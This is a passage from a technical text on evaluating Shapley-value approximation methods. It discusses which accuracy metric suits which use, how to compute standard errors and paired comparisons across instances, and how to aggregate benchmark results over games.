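One should also repeat these analyses at several budgets, because overfitting could contribute to the disagreement between the metrics. At the maximum budget of 20,000 evaluations, a regression with all pairs has about eleven evaluations per coefficient with 60 features and fewer than four with 101. Fumagalli and colleagues found that PolySHAP was again among the best methods on Spearman correlation with paired sampling, so the disagreement for polynomial regression depends partly on the sampling option.

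### Does accuracy on all values carry over to the top k?

In the paper that introduced CMCS, Kolpaczki and colleagues tested whether the methods that best approximate all Shapley values are also best at finding the top features. They used ten games with 10 to 20 features and computed the exact values by enumeration. Three were local games with 14 features each, for an income classifier, an image classifier and a language model that rates film reviews. The other seven were global games, in which a coalition's value is the test performance of a random forest trained only on the coalition's features.

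Their comparison included KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and Stratified SVARM, the version of SVARM that groups coalitions by size. It also included methods designed to find the top $k$, among them CMCS, CMCS@K and Greedy CMCS. Greedy CMCS starts with ordinary CMCS rounds. It then takes every pair of one feature inside the current top set and one outside it, and estimates the probability that the two are in the wrong order. Each later round includes the pair with the highest estimated probability, leaves out the pair with the lowest, and is more likely to include any other pair the higher its estimate. The method therefore uses fewer evaluations on features that are clearly in or out of the top set, which makes its estimates for them less precise.

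Kolpaczki and colleagues varied the budget and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. To make budgets comparable, they computed the values of the empty and full coalitions in advance for every method. They also removed a start-up step from Stratified SVARM that would have taken two evaluations per feature. They kept the 30-round warm-up in CMCS@K, which takes 450 evaluations with 14 features, so CMCS@K can't improve on plain CMCS below that budget.

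They then compared each method's MSE with its inclusion-exclusion error, which measures the largest mistake in the top-$k$ set, on the same games.

| Methods | MSE | Inclusion-exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP and Stratified SVARM | The two best | The two best, in the opposite order |
| CMCS and its variants | Less accurate | Close to the best |
| Permutation sampling against CMCS | Nearly equal | CMCS clearly better |

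The last row is the clearest evidence that accuracy on one metric doesn't fully carry over to another. Kolpaczki and colleagues count $d+1$ evaluations per round for CMCS and $d$ for permutation sampling, so with 14 features the expected MSE of CMCS is only 7% higher than that of permutation sampling. The measured MSEs agreed with this calculation, yet CMCS was much better at finding the top features. Kolpaczki and colleagues attribute this to the positive correlation between CMCS's errors, which helps preserve the order of the estimates.

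The best method for the top $k$ also depended on the type of game and on $k$. For $k = 3$, Stratified SVARM was best on the global games but had no lead on the local ones. This is probably because a model trained on more features usually performs better, so grouping coalitions by size removes much of the variation in their values. In local games, predictions for a single instance depend less on coalition size. Greedy CMCS and CMCS@K mostly performed about as well as KernelSHAP for $k = 3$. When Kolpaczki and colleagues fixed the budget and varied $k$, Greedy CMCS was often best for $k$ near half the number of features.

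KernelSHAP was strong at both tasks, which suggests that a good general method is also a reasonable choice for finding the top features in local explanations. But the results don't justify expecting the other methods to rank the same on top-$k$ precision as they do on MSE.

### Matching the metric to the use

The choice of metric is easiest when we know what people will do with the attributions.

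| Use | Main metric | Settings to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the amounts or adding them up | MSE | Raw or relative error, correction of the sum |
| Showing a short list | Precision@k | $k$, signed or absolute values, treatment of ties |
| Using the order of all features | Spearman correlation | Signed or absolute values, tolerance for small values |

**Amounts.** MSE is suitable when a reader uses the numbers themselves, for example to learn that a person's income raised a predicted risk by 0.05. It is also suitable when we add attributions over groups of features, such as all the features that describe a person's finances. Let $e_i$ be the error of feature $i$, and suppose the errors sum to zero, as they do whenever the estimates have the correct total. Averaged over all groups $G$ of $s$ features, the squared error of the group's total is

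$$\operatorname{average}_{|G|=s}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in G} e_i\Bigr)^2 = \frac{s(d-s)}{d-1}\,\text{MSE}.$$

A random group contains a given feature with probability $s/d$ and a given pair of features with probability $s(s-1)/(d(d-1))$. Since the errors sum to zero, the products $e_i e_j$ over all ordered pairs with $i \neq j$ sum to $-\sum_i e_i^2$. The average is therefore $\sum_i e_i^2$ times the difference between the two probabilities, which gives the formula.

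The factor is the same for every estimator, so the one with the lowest MSE also has the lowest average squared error for group totals. In the worked case, the root-mean-square error for the totals of feature pairs is 0.42 for estimator A, 0.72 for B and 2.4 for C.

Correlations between errors also affect the accuracy of a particular group's total, but in the opposite direction to their effect on ranking. Suppose two estimates each have a variance of 0.01 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of their difference is 0.004 and the variance of their sum is 0.036, whereas both would be 0.02 if the errors were independent. A sampling scheme that makes two features easier to rank can therefore make their total less accurate.

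Precision@k suits explanations that name only a few features, and $k$ should equal the number named. In the United States, for example, lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing a loan, and they typically list up to four. An evaluation of these explanations should use precision@4 on the features that most lowered the chance of approval, because ranking by absolute value would include features that raised it.

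A wrong entry on the list can be a minor mistake. Estimators A and C both list features 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, which replaces an exact value of 8 with one of 7, so the inclusion-exclusion error is only 1. If the list also shows amounts, we should measure the squared error over the listed features as well. Its average is 0.18 for A, 0.5 for B and 8.5 for C. C lists the same two features as A, but gives feature 1's contribution as 14 instead of 10.

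Spearman correlation is suitable when the positions of all features matter, as in the insertion and deletion tests described earlier. Few readers of an explanation for a single prediction need the exact order of its least important features, so Spearman correlation is more often useful as an additional check than as the main metric.

### One primary metric or all three

Reporting all three metrics takes almost no extra computation once the full vectors of estimates are stored, and it helps readers whose use the experimenter didn't anticipate. For example, someone who wants to show a list of two features can't tell from MSE alone that estimator B is the best choice in the worked case.

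Disagreement between the metrics also helps to locate errors. A low MSE with low top-k precision suggests that the Shapley values on either side of the top-k cutoff are close together. High precision with a low Spearman correlation suggests mistakes among the minor features. If the ranking is good but the MSE is high, the estimates may be too large or too small overall, or the errors may be large but leave the order mostly intact, as with estimator C. Each explanation is easy to check against the stored values.

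Reporting several metrics creates a risk that researchers will choose the most favourable result afterwards. The developers of estimators A, B and C could each truthfully state that their method came first. Suppose five methods are equally good and the winner on each metric is random. Each method then has a 20% chance of winning on any one metric, but a 49% chance of winning on at least one of three if the results are independent. In practice the results are correlated, which lowers this figure, but the freedom to choose $k$, a tolerance, and signed or absolute values raises it.

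Combining the metrics into one score still requires choosing which ones to include. If we average the ranks of the three estimators over MSE, precision@2 and Spearman correlation, A comes first with 1.83, ahead of B with 2 and C with 2.17. If we add precision@5 as a fourth metric, A and C tie at 1.88. The average rank also doesn't correspond to any particular use.

It is best to name one primary metric and its settings before running the experiment, and to report the other two as secondary results. The primary metric determines which method the study recommends. The secondary results can limit that recommendation, for instance by showing that the method with the best precision@5 estimates the Shapley values themselves poorly. Separate tables of the best methods for each metric, such as those Muschalik and colleagues provide for MSE and precision@5, let readers choose by the metric that matters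 most to them.

For a general-purpose benchmark, MSE is the most sensible primary metric because a low enough MSE guarantees a correct ranking, while even a perfect ranking score doesn't guarantee accurate values. In large games, however, the MSE is often too high to guarantee the ranking. On Crime, which has 101 features, KernelSHAP's average MSE of 0.57 would guarantee the correct top five only if the fifth- and sixth-ranked values differed by more than 10.7. In such games, one has to measure top-k precision directly.

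Precision@k is a poor primary metric when nearly every method scores 1, as can happen in small games with large budgets. A pilot experiment on separate instances can reveal this in advance, and the experimenter can then lower the budgets to a range where the methods still make mistakes. If the larger budgets are practical for users, however, the relevant result is that all the methods find the right features. Users can then choose a method by MSE or running time.

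## Standard errors across instances

The average error in a benchmark depends on which instances it happens to include. Another 30 loan applicants, drawn at random from the same population, would give a somewhat different average. The standard error of the mean (SEM) estimates the typical size of such differences. If $y_n$ is the score of instance $n$, averaged over its runs, and $\bar y$ is the mean over $N$ independent instances, then

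$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-\bar y)^2}, \qquad \text{SEM} = \frac{s}{\sqrt N}.$$

The standard deviation $s$ measures how much accuracy varies between instances, and adding instances doesn't make it smaller. The standard error of the mean (SEM) measures how precisely we know the mean, and it halves when the number of instances quadruples. A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about two SEMs to each side of the sample mean. The exact multiplier comes from Student's t distribution. It is 2.776 for five instances and 2.045 for 30, and it approaches 1.96 as the number grows.

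Suppose 30 instances have a mean error of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error of the mean is 0.37, and the 95% interval runs from 4.3 to 5.7. An author could report the same data as "5.0 ± 2.0", "5.0 ± 0.37" or "5.0 ± 0.75", so readers can't interpret a ± sign without a label. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist under which paper authors should state whether an error bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error, and which source of variation it captures.

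Fumagalli and colleagues report the mean and standard error of the mean over 30 instances for each PolySHAP game, and Thies and colleagues do the same for each ProxySHAP dataset. Readers must double the error bars in these papers to get roughly a 95% interval. Witter and colleagues instead give the mean and all three quartiles in their tables, and show the mean over 10 runs in their figures.

### Variation between instances and between runs

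The random seed adds a second source of variation. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the true average error between instances, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between runs within an instance. With $N$ instances and $R$ runs of each, the mean has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NR}.$$

Suppose the variance is 4 between instances and 1 within them, and we run the estimator 10 times on each of 30 instances. The variance of the mean is 4/30 + 1/300 = 0.137, so the standard error is 0.37. More runs per instance would reduce only the second term.

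To compute the standard error, we average the ten runs of each instance first and apply the SEM formula to the 30 averages. These have an expected variance of 4 + 1/10 = 4.1, so the standard error is again $\sqrt{4.1/30} = 0.37$, and we don't need to estimate the two variances separately. A common mistake is to put all 300 results into the formula as if they were independent. Their total variance is about 5, which gives $\sqrt{5/300} = 0.13$, nearly three times too small. A nominal 95% interval based on this number would contain the true mean only about half the time.

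The same problem occurs in evaluations of language models, where questions correspond to instances and repeated answers to runs. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against pooling repeated answers. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed the same width, and their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

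Qiu uses a standard formula from survey research, the design effect, which gives the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. With $R$ results per group it is

$$1 + (R-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

In our example $\rho$ is 0.8, so the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. Multiplying the incorrect 0.13 by $\sqrt{8.2}$ gives the correct 0.37.

The two variances are worth estimating when we plan an experiment. To estimate $\sigma_w^2$, we compute the sample variance of the runs on each instance and average over instances. To estimate $\sigma_b^2$, we take the variance of the instance averages and subtract $\sigma_w^2/R$. The next table shows several ways to allocate 300 runs in the example.

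| Instances | Runs per instance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.13 |

The naive standard error of 0.13 is correct only in the last row, where every run explains a new instance. With 30 instances, the standard error cannot fall below 0.365, however many runs are made. Miller gives the corresponding rule for language models, which is that repeating a question stops helping once the variance among its answers, divided by the number of repetitions, is far below the variance between questions.

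Enumeration takes a lot of computation for each extra instance, but a benchmark of tree models could easily use 300 instances instead of 30. At least a few instances should have two or more runs, because a single run doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the seed.

Instances can also be related, for example if several rows describe the same patient or several excerpts come from the same film review. Miller found that accounting for such links tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. The simplest remedy is to draw one instance from each patient or review. Otherwise, we can treat the patients or reviews as the independent units and compute a clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations within each group to the variance.

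### What the claim covers

The 0.37 applies to a claim about all instances that could have been drawn, such as "this estimator has an average error of 5 on applicants like these". A claim about the 30 chosen applicants alone has less uncertainty. Their selection is no longer random, so only the seeds matter, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{NR}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{300}} = 0.058.$$

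*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models. Total noise is the sum of data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. For a fixed set of questions, only prediction noise contributes to the total.

In an intermediate case, the 30 instances are a random sample from a test set of $T$ instances and the claim concerns that test set. We then multiply the first term of the variance by $1 - N/T$. The formula that Qiu tested includes this finite-population correction.

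| The claim covers | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The 30 chosen instances | 0.058 |
| A test set of 100 from which they were drawn | 0.31 |
| The whole population of similar instances | 0.37 |

For a deterministic estimator, the first row would be zero. Most readers want to know how an estimator will perform on their own predictions, so the last row is the usual choice. The smaller number is appropriate for checking whether two versions of a program are equally accurate on a stored set of games.

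None of these standard errors accounts for variation between trained models. All 30 instances of a game normally explain the same random forest or neural network, and a forest trained on other data would define different games. Adding instances can make the SEM very small without showing how the estimator performs on a different model.

### Comparing estimators on the same instances

Error bars around two separate means are a poor way to compare estimators. Some instances are difficult for every method, which widens both bars without affecting which method is better. In the following example, another estimator has 20% less error than estimator A on each of five instances.

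| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Rival | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| Log ratio | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0 |

The error bars for 6.2 ± 2.7 and 5.0 ± 2.2 overlap almost completely, although the rival estimator has the lower error on every instance. If we wrongly treated the two sets of errors as independent, the difference of 1.24 would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2.7^2+2.2^2}$, or about 3.5. Taking the difference on each instance first reduces this to 0.55.

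If a paper reports only the two SEMs, a reader can recover the paired standard error from the correlation $r$ between the methods' scores. Miller recommends publishing this correlation and gives the formula

$$\text{SEM}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SEM}_A^2+\text{SEM}_B^2-2r\,\text{SEM}_A\,\text{SEM}_B}.$$

Here $r$ is 1, so the paired standard error is the difference between the two SEMs. A negative correlation would make it larger than the unpaired one, but this is unlikely when both estimators are run on the same games. Using the same sampled coalitions for both can raise the correlation further.

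In this example, even the 95% interval for the mean paired difference includes zero. With five instances the multiplier is 2.776, and the interval runs from −0.27 to 2.75. The differences are larger on harder instances, and the hardest one contributes more than half of their sum. Ratios remove this dependence, since the rival's error is 0.8 times A's on every instance (a log ratio of −0.22).

In practice, the ratio varies across instances. Suppose the rival's error is 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% lower on the five instances. The log ratios then have a mean of −0.227 and an SEM of 0.044, which give a 95% interval from −0.350 to −0.104. Taking exponentials gives a ratio of 0.80, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.90. We can therefore report that the rival's error is typically 20% lower, with a 95% interval from 10% to 30%.

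When there are several runs per instance, we average each method's MSE over the runs before taking the logarithm, because a single lucky run can have an error close to zero, which makes the log ratio extreme. An error of exactly zero makes the ratio unusable, which is another reason to leave out budgets that cover every coalition.

Log ratios also help in deciding how many instances to use. Miller's sample-size formula, in its simplest form, is

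$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference we want to detect and $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The two constants give a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of finding a real one. If the log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting a 20% reduction in error ($\delta = 0.22$) takes 40 instances. With the usual 30, the smallest reduction we could reliably detect would be about 23%.

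A pilot experiment can provide an estimate of the standard deviation, preferably on instances that the main experiment doesn't use. In Qiu's tests on the template benchmark, concentrating the problems on 10 templates multiplied the standard deviation by a median of 3.52 over 20 divisions of the data, and the median prediction from pilot data was 3.49. Single predictions were wrong by up to 16%.

Counting the instances each method wins requires fewer assumptions. If two methods were equally good, each would win about half of the instances. With 30 instances, a method that wins at least 21 beats chance at the 5% level. Winning five out of five is not quite enough, because one of two equally good methods would win all five by chance in 6% of cases. The count ignores the size of each win, so it can supplement the ratio but not replace it.

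Bars that don't overlap can mislead too. If two independent means have equal SEMs and their one-SEM bars just touch, the means differ by 1.41 standard errors of the difference, and equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time. A lead at many budgets is also weaker evidence than it looks when every point on the curve comes from the same 30 instances, because instances that happen to suit one method suit it at all ten budgets.

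### When a few instances dominate the mean

Approximation errors are often heavily skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. For example, Fumagalli and colleagues report a mean MSE of 3.9 and quartiles of 0.88, 1.2 and 1.4 for permutation sampling without pairing on the 101-feature Crime game. The mean is nearly three times the third quartile, so hardly any instances have an error close to the mean.

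These four numbers imply that the worst quarter of the instances averages about 12 or more. The lowest quarter averages at most 0.88, the next at most 1.2 and the third at most 1.4, so together they contribute at most (0.88 + 1.2 + 1.4)/4 = 0.87 to the mean. The worst quarter must contribute at least the remaining 3.03, and its average is four times its contribution.

The excess could be spread over seven or eight instances or come from a single one. Suppose 29 instances have an error of 1.2 and one has an error of 82.2. The mean is then 3.9, as on Crime, and the SEM is 2.7. The usual 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 9.4, although a squared error can't be negative.

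A misleadingly narrow interval is more dangerous than a wide one, because the reader can't see that the estimate is unreliable. Suppose 2% of instances have an error of 82.2 and the rest have about 1.2, for a true mean of 2.8. A random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none of the high-error instances. The experimenter would then report a mean of about 1.2 with a tiny SEM, and nothing in the data would reveal the problem.

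Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the usual interval for samples this small. The interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the mean of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. They simulated language-model tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, each answered correctly or incorrectly, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Miller recommends these intervals with much larger tests in mind, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions.

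Shapley benchmarks with 30 instances fall in the range that worries Bowyer and colleagues. Their simulations cover right-or-wrong answers, so they don't measure how badly the interval performs for squared errors, but skew makes it unreliable in both settings. Using the t multiplier of 2.045 instead of 1.96 widens the interval by only 4%, far too little to correct for an outlier like the one above.

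Several other summaries are available. The next table applies them to the invented sample with one outlier.

| Summary | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, t interval | 3.9 | −1.6 to 9.4 |
| Mean, bootstrap | 3.9 | 1.2 to 9.3 |
| Geometric mean | 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Median | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.2 |

The median describes a typical instance but doesn't show how bad the worst ones are, so we should report it with the quartiles. For 30 instances, the range from the 10th to the 21st smallest value is a confidence interval for the population median, with a level of just over 95% whatever the shape of the distribution.

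The geometric mean, which is the exponential of the average logarithm, is still affected by the outlier, but much less than the ordinary mean. It also fits the comparison by log ratios, because the exponential of the average log ratio equals the ratio of the two geometric means.

The bootstrap draws 30 instances with replacement from the 30 in the sample, computes the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting means form the interval. In the example, 36% of these resamples leave out the bad instance and others include it several times, so the interval runs from 1.2 to 9.3. Each drawn instance should keep all of its runs and, when we compare methods, the results of every method, so that the comparison remains paired.

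Bootstrap resampling never produces a negative mean-squared error, and it works for medians, ratios of means and other statistics whose standard errors have no simple formula. But it can't account for instances with large errors that the sample missed. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too optimistic in small samples, so switching to the bootstrap doesn't make 30 instances enough.

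The mean and the median can rank methods differently. On Crime without pairing, KernelSHAP has a lower mean MSE than permutation sampling (3.5 against 3.9) but a higher median (1.4 against 1.2). Witter and colleagues report the opposite pattern on their real-estate dataset, where permutation sampling has the lower mean relative error ($2.0\times10^{-8}$ against $2.3\times10^{-8}$) but KernelSHAP has the lower median ($1.8\times10^{-9}$ against $2.8\times10^{-9}$). KernelSHAP's mean there is five times its third quartile.

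The mean suits someone who explains thousands of predictions and cares about the total squared error, because rare failures add to that total. For a single prediction, the median gives a better idea of what error to expect. Removing outliers before averaging serves neither purpose. Inspecting the worst instances individually is better, because a very large error may come from a fault in the game or the program.

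### Error bars on a logarithmic axis

Plots of MSE against the budget usually need a logarithmic vertical axis because the errors span several orders of magnitude. A symmetric error bar looks lopsided on this axis. With a mean of 3.9 and an SEM of 2.7, the bar runs from 1.2 to 6.6. The lower end is the mean divided by 3.3 and the upper end is the mean multiplied by 1.7, so the lower arm looks more than twice as long as the upper one. A reader may conclude that the true mean could easily be much lower but not much higher, which is wrong for skewed errors.

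Error bars can also extend below zero, which a logarithmic axis can't show. Plotting programs may then cut the bar off at the bottom of the figure or omit it. A bar of one SEM can't go below zero, because the SEM of nonnegative values is never larger than their mean. It reaches zero only if a single instance accounts for all the error. A 95% bar for 30 instances extends below zero when the SEM exceeds 49% of the mean, which is common for skewed errors. The checklist mentioned above warns against symmetric bars that include impossible values.

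If the curve shows geometric means, we compute the interval on the logarithms and convert its ends back, which makes the bars symmetric on the logarithmic axis. If the curve shows ordinary means, we can draw the bootstrap interval, with arms of different lengths. A band between the first and third quartiles is also useful, but we should state in the caption that it shows the spread of the instances, because it doesn't narrow as more instances are added.

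A separate panel showing the ratio of two methods' errors at each budget makes them easier to compare than two overlapping bands. A horizontal line at 1 marks equal accuracy, and the interval is computed from the log ratios.

### Scores that cannot exceed 1

Good estimators often reach the maximum precision@k or Spearman correlation of 1. If an estimator finds the correct top five features on all 30 instances, every score is 1, so the standard deviation and SEM are both zero. Reporting "1.00 ± 0.00" would suggest certainty, but the estimator could still fail on the next instance. The bootstrap standard error is also zero, because every resample consists of perfect scores.

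Bowyer and colleagues describe the same failure for language models that answer every question correctly. They recommend intervals designed for counts of successes, which we can use if we record only whether the estimator found the whole set in each instance. For 30 successes out of 30, three such methods give nearly the same interval.

| Method | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, exact but cautious | 0.884 |
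| Wilson score | 0.886 |
| Bayesian, all success rates equally likely beforehand | 0.888 |

The data are therefore compatible with failures on up to about 11% of instances. If each failure involves only one wrong feature, the average precision@5 could be as low as 0.98. Without that assumption, it could be as low as 0.88.

The sample size in the Wilson interval must be the number of instances, not the number of runs. If the estimator ran ten times on each of 30 instances and succeeded every time, entering 300 successes out of 300 would wrongly treat the runs as independent and raise the lower end of the interval to 0.987. A cautious approach is to count an instance as a success only if all its runs found the right set.

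Average precision can take values between 0 and 1 on a single instance, so the yes-or-no methods don't apply to it directly. Miller notes that some reports still use the formula for binary scores, $\sqrt{\bar y(1-\bar y)/N}$, and that it tends to overstate the uncertainty. For example, if 15 instances have a precision of 0.8 and 15 have a precision of 1, the formula gives a standard error of 0.055, but the ordinary SEM is 0.019.

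For precision@5, reporting the ordinary mean together with the number of perfect instances is simpler and easier to interpret than using another method from Bowyer and colleagues, which is meant for scores with several categories. Their method can treat the six possible values of precision@5 as categories. It starts from a uniform prior over the categories' shares and updates it with the observed counts. With only 30 instances, the prior has a strong influence because it acts like one extra instance in each category. Even if all 30 observed scores are 1, the estimated average precision is only 0.92.

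Intervals can also extend past a metric's maximum. A mean Spearman correlation of 0.98 with an SEM of 0.015 gives a 95% interval from 0.95 to 1.01. Cutting the interval off at 1 removes the impossible values but doesn't correct the lower end, which may be too high if the sample missed some bad rankings. The lowest correlation in the sample is worth reporting for this reason.

Paired comparisons of bounded scores often contain many ties. Suppose two methods have the same precision on 22 of 30 instances, while the first is better on six and the second on two. Only eight instances distinguish the methods, and if each method were equally likely to be better on each of them, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. A higher mean precision for the first method would then be weak evidence that it is better.

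### A reporting template

The following table, with invented numbers, shows one way to report a comparison on one game. MSE values are in units of $10^{-5}$.

| | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean MSE (SEM) | 3.2 (0.7) | 2.5 (0.5) |
| Median MSE [quartiles] | 2.0 [1.1, 3.9] | 1.6 [0.9, 3.0] |
| MSE ratio to baseline [95% interval] | | 0.78 [0.68, 0.90] |
| Instances with lower MSE | 8 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
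| Mean precision@5 (SEM) | 0.95 (0.02) | 0.97 (0.01) |
| Instances with all five correct [95% interval] | 23 of 30 [59%, 88%] | 26 of 30 [70%, 95%] |

The one-SEM bars around the two mean errors overlap, but the interval for the ratio excludes 1. The caption should contain everything a reader needs to interpret the numbers:

> These results are for one trained model at a budget of 1,000 evaluations. We drew 30 instances at random from the test set and ran each method five times on each instance. We averaged the runs for each instance before computing any statistic. SEMs measure variation across instances. The MSE ratio is the ratio of geometric means, with a t interval from the 30 log ratios. An instance counts as correct if all five runs found the true top five features, and we give a Wilson interval for the proportion of correct instances.

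A supplementary file should hold one row per instance, method and budget, with the average score, the standard deviation between runs, and the number of failed runs. Readers can use it to compute the paired interval for any two methods, including pairs not compared in the paper.

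## Combining results from different games

A benchmark over many games produces a table of errors, and readers usually want to know which estimator performed best overall. In the OddSHAP experiments, for example, Fumagalli and colleagues tested eleven methods on eight local explanation games with a budget of roughly 100 evaluations per feature. The next table gives the MSE of seven of the methods in units of $10^{-6}$, averaged over 30 instances.

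| Game | $d$ | OddSHAP | RegressionMSR | PolySHAP-3 | LeverageSHAP | Tree proxy | FFD-RD | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 46 | 31 | 80 | 77 | 360 | 1,600 | 620 |
| Estate | 15 | 0.51 | 13 | 0.32 | 340 | 33 | 1.8 | 5,300 |
| ViT16 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 38 | 35 | 46 | 530 | 120 |
| Cancer | 30 | 4.2 | 300 | 40 | 32 | 420 | 0.64 | 110 |
| IL60 | 60 | 1.6 | 9.7 | – | 26 | 49 | – | 130 |
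| CG60 | 60 | 6.2 | 76 | – | 25 | 290 | – | 140 |
| NHANES | 79 | 58 | 240 | – | 620 | 700 | – | 3,500 |
| Crime | 101 | 130,000 | 560,000 | – | 750,000 | 5,300,000 | – | 2,700,000 |

PolySHAP-3 is PolySHAP with pairs and triples, and the tree proxy is RegressionMSR without its residual correction. FFD-RD evaluates a fixed set of coalitions taken from the statistical design of experiments and assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero.

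### One game can decide the mean

The simplest summary is the mean MSE over the eight games, which is 0.34 for permutation sampling and 0.66 for the tree proxy. Crime contributes more than 99% of both means because its output has a much larger scale, so the other seven games barely affect them. Permutation sampling has the lower mean, but the proxy has the lower error on five of the eight games, and on Estate its error is 160 times smaller.

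Changing the units would reverse the result. Expressing the Crime model's predictions in units 100 times as large would reduce every MSE on that game by a factor of 10,000. The means would then be 0.0013 for permutation sampling and 0.0003 for the proxy.

Relative MSE removes the units, but its mean still depends mainly on the hardest games. Witter and colleagues averaged relative errors over eight datasets and found that LeverageSHAP's error was 3.4 times that of the cross-fitted tree version of RegressionMSR. Two datasets, on bike sharing and breast cancer, account for 79% of LeverageSHAP's average, and the ratio is 3.1 on each of them. On the other six, it ranges from 0.66, where LeverageSHAP is better, to 279.

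### Ratios, ranks and wins

To give every game the same weight, we can divide each method's error by that of a reference method on the same game and take the geometric mean of the ratios. For method $A$ and $J$ games, this is

$$G_A = \Bigl(\prod_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\text{MSE}_{A,j}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{ref},j}}\Bigr)^{1/J}.$$

The units cancel in every ratio, and $G_A/G_B$ is the same for any reference. With an arithmetic mean of ratios, the comparison can depend on the reference. If $A$ has twice the error of $B$ on one game and half on another, the geometric mean is 1 for both $A/B$ and $B/A$, but the arithmetic mean is 1.25 for both, which makes each method look worse than the other.

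A method's average rank is the mean of its ranks on the individual games. A win count records only how often one method beats another. The next table shows all four summaries of the same results. The ranks compare the eight methods that ran on every game, which are the five in the table plus MSR, SVARM and FourierSHAP (a proxy method based on a sparse Fourier series).

| Method | Mean MSE | Average rank | Geometric mean ratio to LeverageSHAP | Wins against LeverageSHAP |
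|---|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 0.016 | 1.25 | 0.10 | 8 of 8 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.070 | 2.13 | 0.58 | 6 of 8 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.094 | 2.88 | 1 | |
| Tree proxy | 0.66 | 4.25 | 2.5 | 1 of 8 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.34 | 4.75 | 5.5 | 0 of 8 |

The summaries agree on the first three places, and only the mean MSE puts permutation sampling ahead of the proxy.

The geometric mean reflects the size of each ratio but not whether the errors are large enough to matter. In Witter and colleagues' results, the geometric mean ratio between LeverageSHAP and the tree method is 5.0, or 2.8 without the NHANES dataset. On NHANES, LeverageSHAP's typical error is 0.3% of the size of the exact values, and the tree method's is 0.02%. Few users would notice this difference, but including NHANES nearly doubles the geometric mean. A benchmark therefore needs a threshold, fixed in advance, below which errors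 are treated as negligible.

Average ranks and win counts are not affected by such extremes because they ignore the size of every difference. A gap of one rank can therefore stand for a small or a large difference in error. On DistilBERT, LeverageSHAP ranks one place above PolySHAP-3 with 4% less error, while on Cancer, OddSHAP ranks one place below FFD-RD with 6.6 times FFD-RD's error.

### OddSHAP's average rank and the missing results

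OddSHAP is the most consistent method in the published ranking and has the best average rank, 1.50. It came second on each of the four games with up to 30 features and first on each of the four larger ones. The methods that beat it were PolySHAP-3 on Estate, FFD-RD on Cancer, and RegressionMSR on DistilBERT and ViT16.

PolySHAP-3 and LeverageSHAP tie for third place with an average rank of 3.25, but their averages cover different games. PolySHAP-3 has results only for the four smaller games, where it ranks 4, 1, 4 and 4. LeverageSHAP ranks 3, 6, 3 and 3 on those games, an average of 3.75. Its ranks of 3, 2, 3 and 3 on the larger games bring its average down to 3.25. Good ranks are also easier to get on the larger games, because only eight methods were compared there, versus ten or eleven on the smaller ones.

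We can recompute the ranks on the four smaller games for the ten methods that have results on all of them:

| Method | Published average rank | Average rank on the four shared games |
|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| RegressionMSR | 2.62 | 3.00 |
| PolySHAP-3 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| Tree proxy | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| FFD-RD | 5.75 | 5.50 |
| Permutation sampling | 5.62 | 6.50 |

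PolySHAP-3 now has a better average rank than LeverageSHAP, and FFD-RD has a better one than permutation sampling. However, LeverageSHAP has a lower error than PolySHAP-3 on three of the four games. If we ranked only these two methods, LeverageSHAP would average 1.25 and PolySHAP-3 1.75. PolySHAP-3 leads when all methods are ranked because four others fall between the two on Estate, which puts LeverageSHAP five places behind on that game. Adding or removing a third method can therefore reverse the order of two methods' average ranks.

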